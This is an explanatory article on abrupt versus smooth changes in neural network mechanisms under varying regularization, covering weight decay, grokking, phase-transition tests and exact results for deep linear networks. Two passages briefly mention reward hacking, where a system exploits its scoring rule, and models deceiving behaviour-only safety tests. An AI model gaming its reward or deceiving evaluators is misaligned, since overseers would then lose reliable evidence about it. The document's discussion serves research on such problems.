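# Abrupt versus smooth changes in a neural network's internal mechanism as regularization strength varies

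## Regularization, circuits and what it means to sweep a setting

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Regularization adds something to training that favours simpler solutions. A single number, the regularization strength, usually sets how much simplicity counts relative to accuracy. Most research on regularization is about how this number affects the network's performance, but a smaller body of work examines how it affects what happens inside the network.

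A researcher could train the same small network forty times on the same examples, changing only the strength of weight decay, a common form of regularization that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. She could then work out how each trained network computes its answers. She might find a gradual series, in which network 12 works almost exactly like network 11, and network 40 differs from network 1 only because many small differences have added up. Or she might find a break, with networks 1 to 23 all working one way and networks 24 to 40 all working another. Researchers have found both outcomes, in different networks.

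Such experiments take little compute when the networks are small. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) trained 7,560 networks, one for each cell of an 84-by-90 grid of training settings. But they sorted the grid by the networks' scores, which takes far less work than finding out how each network arrives at its answers.

People concerned with AI risk care whether a model's internal mechanism changes abruptly or smoothly because much safety testing looks only at behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that such testing is not robust to failures like deception. If a small change in a training setting could reorganize a model's internals without changing its scores, a safety check made before the change would be poor evidence about the model after it.

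### Error, penalty and loss

The training error measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, averaged over the training examples. Each choice of weights gives an error, so one can picture the error as the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for each weight. Gradient descent, the basic method of training, repeatedly computes the slope at the current position and takes a small step downhill. The learning rate sets the size of the step. At a minimum, no small step leads lower, so gradient descent stops. At a saddle point the ground is also level, but it rises in some directions and falls in others, like a mountain pass.

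Regularization changes this landscape. Training now minimizes a loss with two parts:

L(θ) = E(θ) + β · R(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, E is the training error, R is a penalty that grows as the solution becomes less simple, and β is the regularization strength. Only the error counts at β = 0, while at very large β the penalty dominates and the best network ignores the data. When the penalty is the sum of squared weights, Ersoy and Wiesner (2025) describe in *Geometry of Learning* how raising β smooths the loss landscape, removes local minima and moves the lowest point towards the origin, where every weight is zero. The loss at any fixed choice of weights changes smoothly with β, but the lowest point can jump when one valley rises above another, which physicists would call a first-order transition.

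Three kinds of penalty are common in this field. The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights, and it shrinks all weights, large ones most. The L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values. It pushes small weights towards zero as strongly as large ones, so it tends to leave many weights at exactly zero. A KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) penalizes what the network computes rather than the size of its weights. Ersoy and Wiesner used one that pushed a network's internal code towards random noise, and saw transitions much like those under L2. Developers who fine-tune language models use another to keep a model's outputs close to those it gave before fine-tuning.

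### What weight decay changes besides simplicity

For plain gradient descent, weight decay and the L2 penalty are the same thing. The slope of the penalty with respect to a weight is 2β times that weight, so one step with learning rate η gives

θ ← (1 − 2ηβ) θ − η ∇E(θ)

where ∇E is the slope of the error. This is an ordinary training step, plus a shrinkage of every weight by the fraction 2ηβ.

Most large models, though, are trained with adaptive optimizers such as Adam rather than plain gradient descent. These optimizers divide each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's slopes have been. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that the equivalence then fails. If the penalty's slope is divided in the same way as the error's slope, weights with a history of steep slopes are penalized less than the rest. Their alternative, AdamW,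 applies the shrinkage separately so that all weights decay at the same rate, and they proved that no ordinary L2 penalty has the same effect. In a simplified version with fixed divisors, AdamW corresponds to a penalty on squared weights that counts weights with larger divisors more heavily. Even momentum, a common addition that carries part of each step into the next, breaks the exact match, according to *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025).

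Two sweeps over the same weight decay values may not be comparable, because sources define weight decay differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical value for training language models, in a formula that multiplies the decay by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, each weight therefore shrinks by one part in ten thousand per step. Loshchilov and Hutter's basic definition does not multiply by the learning rate, so a decay of 0.1 would remove a tenth of every weight at every step.

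A more serious complication is that weight decay alters the speed of learning. In many modern networks, normalization layers make the output insensitive to the overall size of the weights. A step of a given length then turns a short weight vector more than a long one, so shrinking the weights acts like raising the learning rate. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists this higher effective learning rate among the ways weight decay improves performance on new data.

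D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, go further and conclude that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regularizer. They trained an image classifier with the same weight decay and different initial learning rates. The runs ended with the same training error and total weight size, and hence the same regularized loss, but made different numbers of mistakes on new images. On a second image dataset, the best combinations of learning rate and weight decay had roughly the same product. D'Angelo and colleagues also found that weight decay had no regularizing effect on language models that saw their training text about once, and only changed the effective learning rate.

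That conclusion may be too strong for the tiny networks used in most sweeps, but it is still a good reason for caution. If a network's internals change at a weight decay of 0.02, the cause could be the pressure towards simplicity, the change in learning speed, or both. Varying the learning rate as well, as Pracher and colleagues did, helps to separate the two.

### Mechanisms and circuits

A network's mechanism is the computation that turns its inputs into outputs, as opposed to how well it performs. A circuit is the part of the network that carries out one identifiable piece of that mechanism.

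The best-studied small example is modular addition. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. The network receives two whole numbers a and b and must return the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on this task with p = 113 and reconstructed its method from the weights. The network first turns each number into an angle on a circle, which it stores as a sine and a cosine. It then uses trigonometric identities to combine these into the sine and cosine of the sum of the two angles. Finally, for each candidate answer c, it computes a quantity proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), where w sets how far apart neighbouring numbers sit on the circle. This quantity is largest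 when c is correct. The network does this on five circles with different spacings and adds up the results, so that the peaks coincide only at the right answer.

Nanda and colleagues checked their account by intervening in the network. Performance fell to the level of guessing when they removed the five frequencies the circuit uses, and improved slightly when they removed the other 95 per cent of frequencies.

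A plain lookup table with all 12,769 sums would score as well as this circuit but have nothing in common with it, so scores alone cannot tell them apart. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs follow identical probabilities for every input at a given delay. Tests that only set the input and read the output at that delay can never distinguish them, but recording from a single interior unit does so at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

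The same thing happens in networks that nobody designed to be confusing. He and colleagues trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence of ones and zeros had so far contained an odd or an even number of ones. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy. To find the circuit, they replaced the activity of a few internal units with the activity that a different input produces, and checked whether the output changed to match. Two units were enough in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. These counts need careful reading in any study of sudden change, because a set of units qualifies if the replacement works more than 90 per cent of the time. The reported size can therefore change only in whole units, even where the units' contributions change smoothly.

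Researchers can also disagree about whether two mechanisms differ. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that networks with perfect accuracy on modular addition used two distinct algorithms. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) analysed groups of neurons together, including those in two of the original networks, and concluded that both types of network implement the same algorithm.

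### Change over time, with scale and across settings

Researchers use the word "abrupt" for changes along three different axes. One is training time. The standard example is grokking, in which a network starts to perform well on unseen data long after it has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported this in *Grokking* (2022). Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 30 per cent of all pairs of numbers. It soon got those right, but it failed on the remaining pairs until around 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent.

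Another axis is scale, meaning model size or the amount of data or computation. Studies of scale compare models, often from different generations. Nanda and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues in which 30 per cent more parameters was enough to produce reward hacking, where a system exploits flaws in its scoring rule instead of doing the task.

The forty networks at the start of this section vary along the remaining axis, a setting that is fixed within each run but differs between runs. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) reports a sweep of this kind over weight decay, using small transformers trained on modular arithmetic. Below a decay of about 0.016, the networks mostly memorized their training examples. Above it, they increasingly went on to generalize. At a decay of 10, their attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, collapsed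 into identical patterns.

A jump along one axis implies little about the others. Forty networks trained at different regularization strengths could each grok suddenly during training, while their final mechanisms change only gradually from one strength to the next. Even along a single axis, a sudden change in accuracy doesn't imply a sudden change in mechanism. Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit for modular addition grew gradually during the long period when accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low.

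The axes are also easy to confuse, because β affects timing. In Verma's networks, the time to grok fell from 1,090 passes through the data to 83 as weight decay rose from 0.1 to 2. Pracher and colleagues found that this time is inversely proportional to the product of learning rate and weight decay, and they stopped every run after 24,000 steps. Many of the networks they classed as memorizing had not trained long enough to generalize. By their formula, longer training would move this boundary between memorizing and generalizing to weaker decay, and unlimited training would remove it. Their theory also predicts a second boundary, a cutoff at strong decay beyond which the network cannot generalize however long it trains.

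### Fresh and annealed sweeps

A sweep over β can be fresh or annealed. In a fresh sweep, the researcher starts from new random weights at every value of β. In an annealed sweep, she trains one network, changes β by a small amount, and continues training from the current weights.

The choice of sweep affects the result. Ersoy and Wiesner ran both kinds on networks with two hidden layers, trained to learn a simple statistical relationship between numbers. In both sweeps the networks abruptly switched to the trivial solution, with all weights near zero, but the fresh networks did so at a clearly lower β. Close to that point, some fresh networks still reached the useful solution while others, at the same β, did not. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute this to the loss landscape having two minima there, a useful one and one at the origin. An annealed network is already in the useful minimum and tends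 to stay there, while a fresh network may end up in either, depending on where it starts.

A fresh sweep therefore shows what training is likely to find at a given β, while an annealed sweep shows how far one particular solution can adapt as β changes before it breaks down. Both can mislead. In a fresh sweep, neighbouring networks differ in their random starting weights as well as in β, and the starting weights alone can change the circuit. For example, He and colleagues found that language models trained identically except for the random seed needed either two or three attention heads to carry the same answer. With only one network per value, a break between network 23 and network 24 could be due to chance. Partly for this reason, Verma trained at least ten networks for most values and thirty for some.

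An annealed sweep removes chance differences between neighbouring networks, but all its networks derive from the same initial one, and the later ones have had more training in total. Networks can also stay in an old solution well after a better one has become available, which delays the jump. Running the sweep backwards, from strong regularization to weak, reveals this delay. If the network returns to its old solution at a different β from the one where it left, the result depends partly on the starting point.

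## What makes a change abrupt, and how to test for it

Suppose that training always found the best possible network at every β. Networks would then never stay in an outdated solution, and any jump left in a sweep would come from the loss landscape itself. Definitions of abrupt change start from this ideal case. They concern the minimal loss, the lowest value that the loss can take at a given β:

L*(β) = min over θ of [E(θ) + β · R(θ)]

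### Two solutions that trade places

Take a landscape with only two good solutions. Solution A fits the data closely but needs large weights. Its error is 0.02 and its squared norm (another name for the L2 penalty, R) is 50. Solution B has an error of 0.10 and a squared norm of only 10. Their losses are straight lines in β:

A: 0.02 + 50β

B: 0.10 + 10β

A has the lower loss at β = 0.001 (0.07 against 0.11), but B has the lower loss at β = 0.003 (0.13 against 0.17). The losses are equal when 40β = 0.08, so they cross at β = 0.002, where both are 0.12.

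The minimal loss is continuous at this point, where it equals 0.12, but its slope falls from 50 to 10 as the best network switches from A to B. The error jumps from 0.02 to 0.10, while the penalty term, β · R, drops from 0.10 to 0.02. Both changes are 0.08, so they cancel in the loss. A and B may lie far apart and use quite different mechanisms.

In a real network the weights shift a little within each valley as β changes, so the lines are slightly curved, but they cross in the same way. Physicists call this a level crossing. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) traces the jumps in linear networks with several hidden layers to level crossings.

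### First order, second order and crossover

*Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Ziyin and Ueda, 2022) classifies transitions by the minimal loss, L*(β). A transition at some value of β has order k if the k-th derivative of L*(β) is the lowest one that is discontinuous there. The physicist Paul Ehrenfest devised this scheme for the free energy of materials, and the paper applies it to the minimal loss instead.

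In a zeroth-order transition, the loss would jump. In a first-order transition, the loss is continuous but its slope jumps, as in the example of A and B. In a second-order transition, the slope is also continuous, but its rate of change jumps.

A second-order transition needs a continuous range of solutions. Suppose that for every squared norm s ≥ 0 there is a solution with error (1 − s)². The loss is then (1 − s)² + βs, which is lowest at s = 1 − β/2. When β is above 2, this formula gives a negative squared norm, which is impossible, so the best solution stays at s = 0. As β increases, the squared norm therefore falls to zero and stays there, with a kink at β = 2 but no jump. The minimal loss is β − β²/4 below this threshold and 1 above it. Its slope falls smoothly to zero at β = 2, but its second derivative jumps from −1/2 to 0.

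A crossover is a fast but smooth change, meaning that every derivative is continuous. If it is measured at only a few values of the regularization strength β, it can look just like a jump. Smooth changes can also be slow. For example, a network with a single weight w, error (1 − w)² and penalty βw² has its best weight at 1/(1 + β), which shrinks steadily as β increases and has no threshold.

In everyday use, an order parameter is any measured quantity that shows which regime a network is in. Ziyin and Ueda define it more strictly, as a single number that can stand in for all the weights, so that minimizing a simpler loss over this number alone gives the correct minimal loss at every β. In the linear networks they study, the norm of the last layer is such a number, and it is zero exactly when the network has learned nothing. They note that other layers would also work.

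The choice of quantity to plot affects how abrupt a transition looks. In the second-order example, at β = 1.98, one per cent below the threshold, the squared norm is 0.01 and the norm, its square root, is 0.1. The norm therefore falls ten times as far over the last one per cent, so its curve drops much more steeply there, although the transition is the same. Ziyin and Ueda measured this square-root shape in networks with one hidden layer.

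### Why the loss never jumps

For a network with fixed weights, E and R are constants, so its loss is a straight line in β with intercept E and slope R. Each possible network has such a line, and the minimal loss at each β is the height of the lowest line there.

A curve of this kind is always concave, meaning that it never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points. To see this, take a value β between β₁ and β₂ and write it as tβ₁ + (1 − t)β₂, with t between 0 and 1. For any network,

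E + βR = t(E + β₁R) + (1 − t)(E + β₂R) ≥ t L*(β₁) + (1 − t) L*(β₂)

This holds for every network, including the best one at β, so L*(β) is at least as high as the right-hand side, which is the definition of concavity.

A concave curve cannot have a jump, except possibly at an end of its range, here β = 0. Ziyin and Ueda prove continuity in a different way that also covers β = 0. If β changes by a small amount ε, the loss of a fixed network changes by only ε times the squared norm of its weights, so a small enough ε makes this change smaller than any supposed jump. The proof does not require the network to be linear.

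The penalty of the best network can also only fall, or stay the same, as β rises. Let network 1 be the best at β₁ and network 2 the best at a larger β₂. Then

E₁ + β₁R₁ ≤ E₂ + β₁R₂

E₂ + β₂R₂ ≤ E₁ + β₂R₁

Adding the two lines and cancelling the errors gives (β₂ − β₁)(R₂ − R₁) ≤ 0, so R₂ ≤ R₁. The first line then gives E₂ ≥ E₁, so stronger regularization never lowers the training error of the best network.

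A loss curve is a poor way to detect a change of mechanism. The slope of the minimal loss with respect to regularization strength equals the penalty of the best network, so a first-order transition appears only as a bend. The penalty is more informative. When Ziyin and Ueda trained linear networks with two hidden layers, the training loss stayed continuous through the threshold, at a β of roughly 0.15, while the penalty term dropped from a nonzero value to zero. Two isolated solutions can trade places only if their penalties differ, because otherwise their losses, plotted against regularization strength, are parallel lines and never cross.

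But the penalty is a single number, so a drop from 50 to 10 could come from a new algorithm or from the old one with fewer redundant neurons. One mechanism could also change gradually into another without any kink in the loss.

### The shape of the trade-off

Whether the best network changes abruptly or smoothly as the regularization strength β varies depends on the available trade-offs between accuracy and simplicity. A curve called the Pareto front shows these trade-offs by plotting the lowest error any network can reach at each value of the penalty. The best network at a given β lies where a straight line with slope −β touches this curve from below. As β rises, the line gets steeper and the point of contact moves towards smaller penalties.

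*A multiobjective optimization approach to statistical mechanics* (2013) shows how the shape of this curve determines the way the point of contact moves. If the curve bulges downwards everywhere and covers every slope, the point of contact slides along it smoothly. If the curve has a dent, the point of contact jumps across the dent, which is a first-order transition. If the curve ends at a finite slope, the point of contact reaches the end and stays there, which is a second-order transition. In the second-order example above, the curve (1 − s)² reaches s = 0 with a slope of −2, so the threshold is at β = 2. Seoane and Solé (2015), in *Multiobjective Optimization and Phase Transitions*, argue that thermodynamic phase transitions follow from the same geometry.

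A dent means that some networks are never the best at any β. For example, a third solution C, with a squared norm of 30 and an error of 0.07, has a loss of 0.13 at β = 0.002, while A and B each have a loss of 0.12. A has a lower loss than C at smaller β, and B does at larger β, so no sweep over β will find C, however fine it is.

If C's error is lowered to 0.05, C becomes the best solution for every β between 0.0015 and 0.0025, and the single jump splits into two smaller ones. With enough good compromises like C, the jumps would be too small to notice. For modular addition, how abrupt the change is depends largely on whether a network that memorizes some sums and calculates the rest is a good compromise.

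### Noise and system size

Most training is noisy, because each step uses a small random batch of examples. Near β = 0.002, a noisy network could end up in either A or B. In the simplest model, which comes from statistical physics, the probability of a solution is proportional to exp(−loss/T), where T is the amount of noise. The probability of ending up in B is then

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp((0.08 − 40β)/T))

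The probability follows a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. With T = 0.01, it rises from 12 per cent at β = 0.0015 to 88 per cent at β = 0.0025. With a tenth of the noise (T = 0.001), the same rise happens between 0.00195 and 0.00205, and the curve becomes a true step only at T = 0.

The formula assumes that the two valleys are equally wide and that networks have enough time to move between them. A wider valley would attract more networks and shift the midpoint. Ladewig and colleagues point out that moves between valleys are rare, because noise has to push the network over a barrier.

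Increasing a system's size makes the switch sharper, as lowering the noise does. If each of the system's N parts adds the same amount to the loss difference between A and B, the exponent in the formula grows N-fold and the switch becomes N times narrower. *Finite size scaling of the balls in boxes model* reports this pattern for a simple physical system. Near a first-order transition, the average state moves between two values over a range of the control parameter proportional to 1/N. The apparent threshold also shifts with size, by an amount proportional to 1/N.

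In any finite, noisy system the averages are smooth, so every change would be a crossover under Ehrenfest's definition. A strict transition therefore requires either zero noise or infinite size. Ladewig and colleagues assume zero noise, so they can speak of exact transitions in small networks. They leave open whether these survive as true transitions in very large networks with noise.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, takes the other route and asks how a series of smooth curves approaches a step as the systems grow. Near the threshold β_c, the measured curve for size N should look like

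A_N(β) ≈ F((β − β_c) · N^(1/ν))

where F is one fixed shape and ν is a constant that sets how fast the change sharpens. With ν = 1, the width shrinks as 1/N. In a crossover, by contrast, the width stops shrinking at some size.

### How averaging smears a jump

Datasets are random too, and each can have its own threshold. Ladewig and colleagues studied this effect in linear networks, using singular values as order parameters. Each singular value measures how strongly a network has learned one independent pattern that links inputs to outputs. It becomes non-zero at a definite β when data is unlimited, but in a finite dataset the correlations vary by chance, and so does the threshold. Averaging over between 1,000 and 100,000 datasets turned the sharp onset into a smooth curve, both in networks with one hidden layer and in networks with two.

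In the example of A and B, suppose that A's error varies evenly between 0 and 0.04 across datasets, instead of always being 0.02. The tie then falls anywhere between β = 0.0015 and 0.0025. Every network still jumps, but the average squared norm over all datasets falls in a straight line across this range.

This is easy to confuse with the effect of noise if only the average is reported, because noise spread the switch over about the same range when T was 0.01. Repeated runs on a single dataset would separate the two. At the same β, networks trained on the same data would end up in different solutions if noise is the cause, but would differ only across datasets if the datasets are the cause. More training examples should also narrow the spread between datasets, since chance correlations weaken as n grows.

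Averaging over tasks has the same effect. Zhao describes a model in which a network acquires skills one at a time, each abruptly. The total loss is the sum of how often each missing skill is needed, so it declines smoothly when there are many skills with different frequencies. A sweep that records only the average loss over a varied test set could therefore miss dozens of sudden changes.

### Tests for an abrupt change

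In ideal measurements, the three kinds of change would differ as follows.

| Test | First-order transition | Second-order transition | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer grid of β | The largest step between neighbours keeps its size | The steps shrink, but a kink remains | The steps shrink and the curve becomes smooth |
| Many seeds near the threshold | Two separate clusters | One cluster | One cluster |
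| Sweeps up and down | Jumps at different β | The same curve both ways | The same curve both ways |
| Larger systems | The switch narrows towards a step | The kink sharpens | The width levels off |

The simplest test is to use a finer grid of β values. If the change is smooth, halving the spacing eventually halves the largest difference between neighbouring networks. If the best solution jumps, the largest difference stays the same. A second-order transition with the square-root shape falls in between, because halving the spacing reduces the largest difference only to about 71 per cent of its previous value. A grid can show only that a change is narrower than the spacing, not that it has zero width.

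All of this requires an order parameter that can vary continuously. A count of the units in a circuit cannot, and neither can accuracy under some scoring rules.

The order parameter should also measure the mechanism itself. For modular addition, it could be the loss in accuracy when a researcher removes the frequencies that the trigonometric circuit uses. Zhao sets a higher standard for claiming a new mechanism, which includes a feature or circuit that predicts the ability, an intervention that removes the ability, and another that restores it.

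#### Clusters across seeds

Near a first-order threshold, networks trained from different random seeds should fall into two groups, with few in between. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) show the value and limits of this test in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, though they varied model size rather than β. They trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds on addition problems of length up to 35 and tested them at length 40. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. As size grew, the most common accuracy jumped at one point, but the mean accuracy and the share of successful networks changed much more gradually.

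Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they replaced all-or-nothing accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer, so strict scoring did not produce the clusters. For multiple-choice questions, they made 80 copies of a language model with half a billion parameters, gave each copy new random weights in its last attention layer and output layer, and trained it further. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far results depart from a single-peaked distribution, rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001).

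*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links this kind of randomness to mechanisms. It studied Pythia language models in five sizes, with ten seeds per size. During training, a model's performance on a task rose suddenly when the model learned the attention patterns that matter for that task.

Two clusters show that networks come in two distinct kinds, but the proportions can shift gradually over a wide range of β, so there may be no definite β at which networks switch from one kind to the other. Results from a sweep should therefore include the share of networks in each cluster at every β, not just the average or one typical run.

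Finding two clusters at a single network size also doesn't establish the order of a transition. *Study of the order of the phase transition* describes computer simulations of a physical field on a lattice that showed hysteresis and two separate peaks in energy, the standard signs of a first-order transition. But the distance between the peaks shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the lattice. If that continued, the peaks would merge in an infinite system, and the transition would be second-order. *Detecting Multiple Phase Transitions in Lattice Systems with Intrinsic Dimensions* (2026) likewise treats two peaks as only suggestive and checks whether they stay apart as the lattice grows. The equivalent test for neural networks would measure the gap between clusters at several network sizes.

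#### Hysteresis

According to *Phase transitions in quantum chromodynamics*, a review of the physics of nuclear matter, near a first-order transition the state a system settles into depends on where it starts, which isn't true near a second-order transition. Ladewig and colleagues calculate why this happens in linear networks with several hidden layers. A useful solution exists as a local minimum below one value of β, but becomes the best solution only below a second, lower value. Between the two values it is metastable, so whether β is swept up or down, the network jumps only after passing the point where the two solutions are equally good, and that point lies somewhere between the two jumps.

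Slow training can produce a similar result, because a network given too little time at each β lags behind even a smooth change. The lag is worst at a second-order threshold, where learning slows down. For networks with one hidden layer, Ladewig and colleagues derive that the vanishing singular value decays there as one over the square root of training time instead of exponentially. Longer training at each β should close a gap caused by this lag, but it does much less to a gap caused by a barrier.

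#### Size

Tests of sharpening take the most compute because they need networks of several sizes. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) adapts a procedure from physics to make these tests rigorous. The first step is to choose a measure of size and an order parameter. The second is to plot the Binder cumulant, a number that summarizes the shape of the order parameter's distribution, against the control parameter. The curves for different sizes should cross at one common value. The peak in the fluctuations should then keep growing with size as a power law instead of levelling off. It makes sense to ask about the order of the transition only after these checks. A claim can fail at any of these steps. Applied to grokking, the procedure gave strong evidence against a smooth crossover but left the order undecided.

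#### Failed optimization

A break in a sweep may only mean that training stopped finding the best solution. Ziyin and Ueda trained linear networks with two hidden layers from small and from larger starting weights. Over a wide range of β, one of the two groups got stuck in a local minimum. For non-linear networks of the same depth, they therefore trained from three starting-weight scales at each β and used the lowest loss to estimate the minimum.

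Training settings can also move the break. *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (2025) notes that the jump typically comes at a larger β than the calculated critical value, and that the gap depends on the learning rate, the training algorithm and the initialization. Ersoy and Wiesner warn that gradient descent, because it moves in discrete steps, can leave a valley before the valley has disappeared. Depending on the step size, the jump can therefore come at a smaller β instead.

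Researchers can use the straight-line argument to find runs that missed the minimum loss, without further training. A network with error E and penalty R has loss E + βR at any β, so recording E and R for each network in a sweep is enough to compare them all at each β. If a network trained at β = 0.001 would have a lower loss at β = 0.002 than the network trained there, the second run missed the minimum. Some run also missed it if the training error of the final networks falls anywhere as β rises, or if their loss jumps.

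## Networks that can be solved exactly

For most networks, nobody can calculate the minimal loss, so researchers estimate it by comparing training runs. Deep linear networks are the main exception. Theorists have worked out how their best solutions depend on the regularization strength β, which shows at what values of β a solution changes and whether the change is abrupt.

An ordinary network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, applies a non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers, and repeats these two operations in layer after layer. A deep linear network leaves out the non-linear functions. With m layers of weights, its output for an input x is

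W_m · … · W₂ · W₁ · x

A network with one hidden layer has m = 2, and a network with two hidden layers has m = 3. The matrices multiply out to a single end-to-end matrix W, so extra layers do not let the network compute anything new.

Adding layers to a linear network changes how it learns, because the effect of changing one weight depends on the weights in all the other layers. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that deep linear networks go through long plateaus followed by rapid drops in error, much as simulated non-linear networks do. The review *Neural networks* (2023) describes the underlying pattern, in which the network learns the links between inputs and outputs one at a time.

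Results about linear networks may carry over to nonlinear networks, at least under strong regularization. Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, point out that smooth activation functions such as tanh are almost straight lines near zero. Strong regularization makes all weights small, so the network behaves much like a linear one.

### Depth determines the order of the transition

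Ziyin and Ueda proved that in deep linear networks with an L2 penalty and a single output, the kind of transition depends on the number of hidden layers.

With no hidden layer, the network is ordinary linear regression and has no transition. The formula for its minimal loss is infinitely differentiable in β for all β > 0.

A network with one hidden layer has a second-order transition when β equals the input-output correlation. This correlation is the length of the vector obtained by multiplying each input by its correct output and averaging over the data.

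With two or more hidden layers, the transition is first-order. Ziyin and Ueda proved that it happens at some β above zero, but they found no general formula for the threshold.

Beyond the threshold, the best network has only zero weights and outputs zero for every input. Simulations agreed with the theorems. They showed the jump mentioned earlier, at a β of about 0.15 with two hidden layers, and a kink with one hidden layer at a β of about 0.45, which is close to the correlation in the data. Linear regression showed neither a jump nor a kink.

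With one hidden layer, the threshold depends on the strength of the signal relative to the penalty, and not on the number of neurons. Ziyin and colleagues show that if the two layers have different regularization strengths, the geometric mean of those strengths replaces β. In deeper networks, the width of the layers, the variance of the inputs and any noise inside the neurons also affect where the solution changes.

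### Why a third layer of weights causes a jump

The smallest possible case, a network with one input, one output and one weight per layer, is enough to explain these results. Its end-to-end weight is w = w₁ · w₂ · … · w_m. The symbol η now stands for the average product of input and correct output, rather than the learning rate. If the input has an average square of 1, the error is (w − η)² plus a constant, so the best end-to-end weight without regularization is η.

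The penalty, however, depends on the individual weights. A network with three layers can reach w = 8 as 2 · 2 · 2, with a squared norm of 12, or as 8 · 1 · 1, with a squared norm of 66. Weights of equal size are always cheapest, because an arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean of the same numbers:

(w₁² + … + w_m²) / m ≥ (w₁² · … · w_m²)^(1/m) = |w|^(2/m)

The two sides are equal when all the weights have the same size. The best network therefore minimizes

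(w − η)² + mβ · |w|^(2/m)

An L2 penalty on the separate weights becomes a different penalty on the end-to-end weight, with a shape that depends on depth. In *Deep Weight Factorization*, Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version, in which a product of m factors replaces each weight of an arbitrary network. The factored and unfactored forms of the problem have the same local and global minima. Kolb and colleagues use this equivalence to train sparse networks, in which most weights are zero.

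For m = 1, the penalty is βw², as in ridge regression. The best weight is η/(1 + β), which has no threshold, as in the earlier example with a single weight.

For m = 2, the penalty is 2β|w|, as in the lasso, a statistical method that sets unimportant weights to zero. The best weight is η − β when β is below η and zero otherwise. Statisticians call this soft thresholding. The weight reaches zero continuously but with a kink at β = η, so the transition is second-order.

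For m = 3, the penalty is 3β|w|^(2/3), which rises steeply near zero and then flattens. Raising w from 0 to 0.001 adds 0.03β to the penalty but lowers the error by only about 0.002η. The best weight is therefore either zero or large, and it must jump between the two at some β.

To find that β, write w = s³, where s is the size of the weight in each layer. Compared with a network whose weights are all zero, the loss is

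s⁶ − 2ηs³ + 3βs²

At the tie between the two solutions, this expression is zero and so is its slope. Dividing out the common factors gives two equations:

s⁴ − 2ηs + 3β = 0

s⁴ − ηs + β = 0

Subtracting one from the other gives ηs = 2β, and substituting this back gives s⁴ = β. The tie is therefore at β = (η/2)^(4/3), where the learned weight is w = η/2. As β rises from zero, the best weight shrinks from η to η/2, then drops abruptly to zero. Statisticians had already solved this minimization as a problem in its own right, and *Iterative thresholding algorithm based on non-convex method for modified lp-norm regularization minimization* (2018) gives the same threshold for β.

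The learned solution remains a local minimum past the tie, as long as s⁴ − ηs + β = 0 has a positive solution. This holds up to β = 3(η/4)^(4/3), about 19 per cent above the tie, where w has shrunk to η/4. Between the tie and this value of β, the learned solution is metastable, which causes the hysteresis in annealed sweeps.

These formulas roughly match Ziyin and Ueda's simulations. For η = 0.45, the formulas give a tie at 0.137, and the learned solution disappears at 0.163. The simulated jump is between these values, at about 0.15. The comparison is loose because the formulas assume a noise-free network and inputs with a mean square of 1.

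### The solution at zero

In the three-layer case, a network with all weights at zero is also a local minimum, however weak the regularization. Giving each of the m layers a small weight s lowers the error by about 2ηs^m but raises the regularization penalty by mβs². With three layers, the reduction in error scales as s³, so the penalty outweighs it when s is small enough.

With m = 1, the gain is proportional to s and the penalty to s², so the gain is larger when s is small enough. With m = 2, both are proportional to s², and the gain is larger only if η exceeds β. With m = 3 or more, the penalty is larger when s is small enough. Ziyin and colleagues prove this last result for networks of any width with two or more hidden layers.

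This matters for fresh sweeps, because new networks start with small weights. When η = 0.95 and β = 0.2 (well below the tie at 0.371), if all three weights start at the same size, below about 0.21, training shrinks them to zero, even though the learned solution has a much lower loss. According to Ziyin and colleagues, the usual ways of choosing starting weights can start a deep network where training shrinks its weights to zero when the input-output correlation is weak. They add that weight decay creates this bad local minimum, since a deep linear network without it has none.

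The jump is larger in deeper networks. Ladewig and colleagues derive where the tie occurs for any number of layers. The results below are for η = 0.95.

| Weight layers (m) | Penalty on the end-to-end weight | β at the threshold | Best weight just below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | βw² | none | – |
| 2 | 2β·\|w\| | 0.950 | 0 |
| 3 | 3β·\|w\|^(2/3) | 0.371 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 4β·\|w\|^(1/2) | 0.252 | 0.633 |
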